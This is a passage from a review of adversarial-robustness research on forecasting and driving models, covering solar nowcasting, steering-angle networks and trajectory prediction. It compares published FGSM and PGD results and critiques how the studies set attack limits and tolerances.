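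FGSM multiplied RMSE by 5 to 16 on sunny days, when clean errors are low, and by 2 to 5 on cloudy days. Measured in kilowatts, however, the attack added more error on cloudy days for all three models.

These errors also seem to cover the whole test set, although the attacker altered only 30% of the images. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is consistent with this. If the errors do cover the whole set, the ANN's sunny-day RMSE of 8.74 kW corresponds to about 16 kW on the altered images alone.

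FGSM did more damage than PGD to every model. Tusher and colleagues attribute this to the small budgets, but their image-quality figures suggest that PGD did not use its full budget, as also happened in the tests by Su and colleagues. For SUNSET and FEMUS-Nowcast, PGD changed the pixels about 15% less than FGSM did with the same budget.

The team also trained FEMUS-Nowcast on attacked images. This cut its RMSE under FGSM on sunny days from 3.28 to 0.43 without raising its RMSE on clean images. On cloudy days, FGSM lowered the trained model's error from 3.05 to 2.86, which suggests that the attack no longer worked properly. According to the paper's pseudocode, the team created the attacked test images before training this model, so they did not compute the attack against it. The pseudocode also takes the altered training images from the test set, but the text describes them as training data.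 If the pseudocode is correct, the training data included altered versions of some test images.

### Steering angles

Attacks on driving models started with networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) reports attacks on two such networks, which were, to its authors' knowledge, the first on convolutional networks for regression.

A year later, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, compared three steering models. They assume an attacker who installs malware that alters images before they reach the model. An attack succeeds if it moves the predicted angle by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to turn the car in a clearly wrong direction. The table shows success rates for three of their five attacks: a repeated version of FGSM, an optimisation method,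 and AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce the changes.

| Model | Clean RMSE | Repeated FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.091 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Epoch | 0.096 | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Nvidia DAVE-2 | 0.106 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

VGG16 was the most accurate model and resisted repeated FGSM best, but Epoch did slightly better under the optimisation attack. Against the strong attacks, all three models failed so often that the order hardly matters. Repeated FGSM used a setting of 0.01, while AdvGAN could change a pixel by up to 0.3. Because the attacks had different limits, their success rates do not show which method searches better.

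In tests by Deng, Zheng and colleagues, Epoch had five times as many parameters as DAVE-2 but was almost twice as easy to attack with repeated FGSM. This gives little support to their recommendation of complex models as more resilient.

The same change to a model can also improve both accuracy and robustness. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports that adding attention modules to two networks improved their accuracy on clean images and increased their robustness to FGSM and PGD attacks by up to 56%.

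### Paths of other road users

Later work turned to models that predict where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. These models are usually measured by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and true positions. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports that attacks raised ADE by 167% on average. It treats half a lane width, 1.85 metres, as a deviation that matters on the road.

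The attacker in these studies may be another driver. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, used a model of vehicle dynamics to keep the attacking car's path realistic. Such an attacker actually drives differently rather than falsifying a record, so the true future may change as well. The definition of adversarial error used for load forecasts keeps the outcome fixed, and anyone testing path predictions has to decide whether that still makes sense. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, built a benchmark that can alter both past and future paths. It trains and tests all models under the same conditions, which should make their rankings easier to compare.

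In at least one case, robust training only slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), it lowered one model's average displacement error (ADE) under attack from 5.09 to 2.73 and raised its clean ADE from 1.86 to 1.91.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that predict a test car's own path at three crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each model reads 97 numbers that describe the car, the lane and nearby traffic. Without an attack, ADE was between 0.05 and 0.07 metres. FGSM raised it to between 1.1 and 1.5 metres. As expected, PGD, the stronger method, raised it further, to between 3.2 and 3.9 metres.

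The paper concludes that models with nearly identical clean errors differ substantially in robustness. The order under PGD does change from crossing to crossing, but averaged over the three crossings, the models' ADEs are 3.57, 3.58 and 3.58 metres. The clean ranking is no more stable. Mohan and colleagues measured clean error separately for each attack, and one model's figure varied by up to 0.013 metres, about as much as the models differ from each other. The correlation with the ranking under PGD depends on which measurement the reader uses:

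| Crossing | ρ, clean error from the run without an attack | ρ, clean error from the PGD run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The attack's limit of 0.05 applies to all 97 numbers in their original units. A change of 0.05 moves a nearby car by only 5 centimetres, but it can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres if lane curvature is in inverse metres. The attack also changes the code for the type of road user and the markers that are either 0 or 1, which creates inputs that the car's software would never produce.

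### What each field must set for itself

Testers in every field need to state the limits on the attacker, check that the attack is strong, and report both clean and adversarial error. The satellite budget has two possible meanings, the PGD attack on sky images was weak, and the steering results include only success rates under attack, so each falls short on one of these requirements. The settings below depend on the field.

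| Field | Tolerance used | Limits on the changes | Who can alter the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | A local extreme above the 99th percentile | Normal observation noise, plus consistency between places and variables | A satellite operator, or someone who breaks into its systems |
| Solar power from images | None stated | Image quality good enough to hide the changes | Someone on the link between camera and control system |
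| Steering | 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1 | Size of pixel changes | Malware in the car |
| Paths of road users | 1.85 m, half a lane width | What a real vehicle can do | Another driver, or an intruder in the car's software |

A tolerance expressed as forecast error may not reflect the harm an error causes. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) covers 17 studies, most of which used simple distance measures, and points out that a large average error need not cause a collision. Predicting a car's position two metres too far ahead on an empty road may be harmless, while the same error to the side could put it in the wrong lane. Weather and power forecasts have the same problem, since a false storm warning does far more harm over a city than over open sea.
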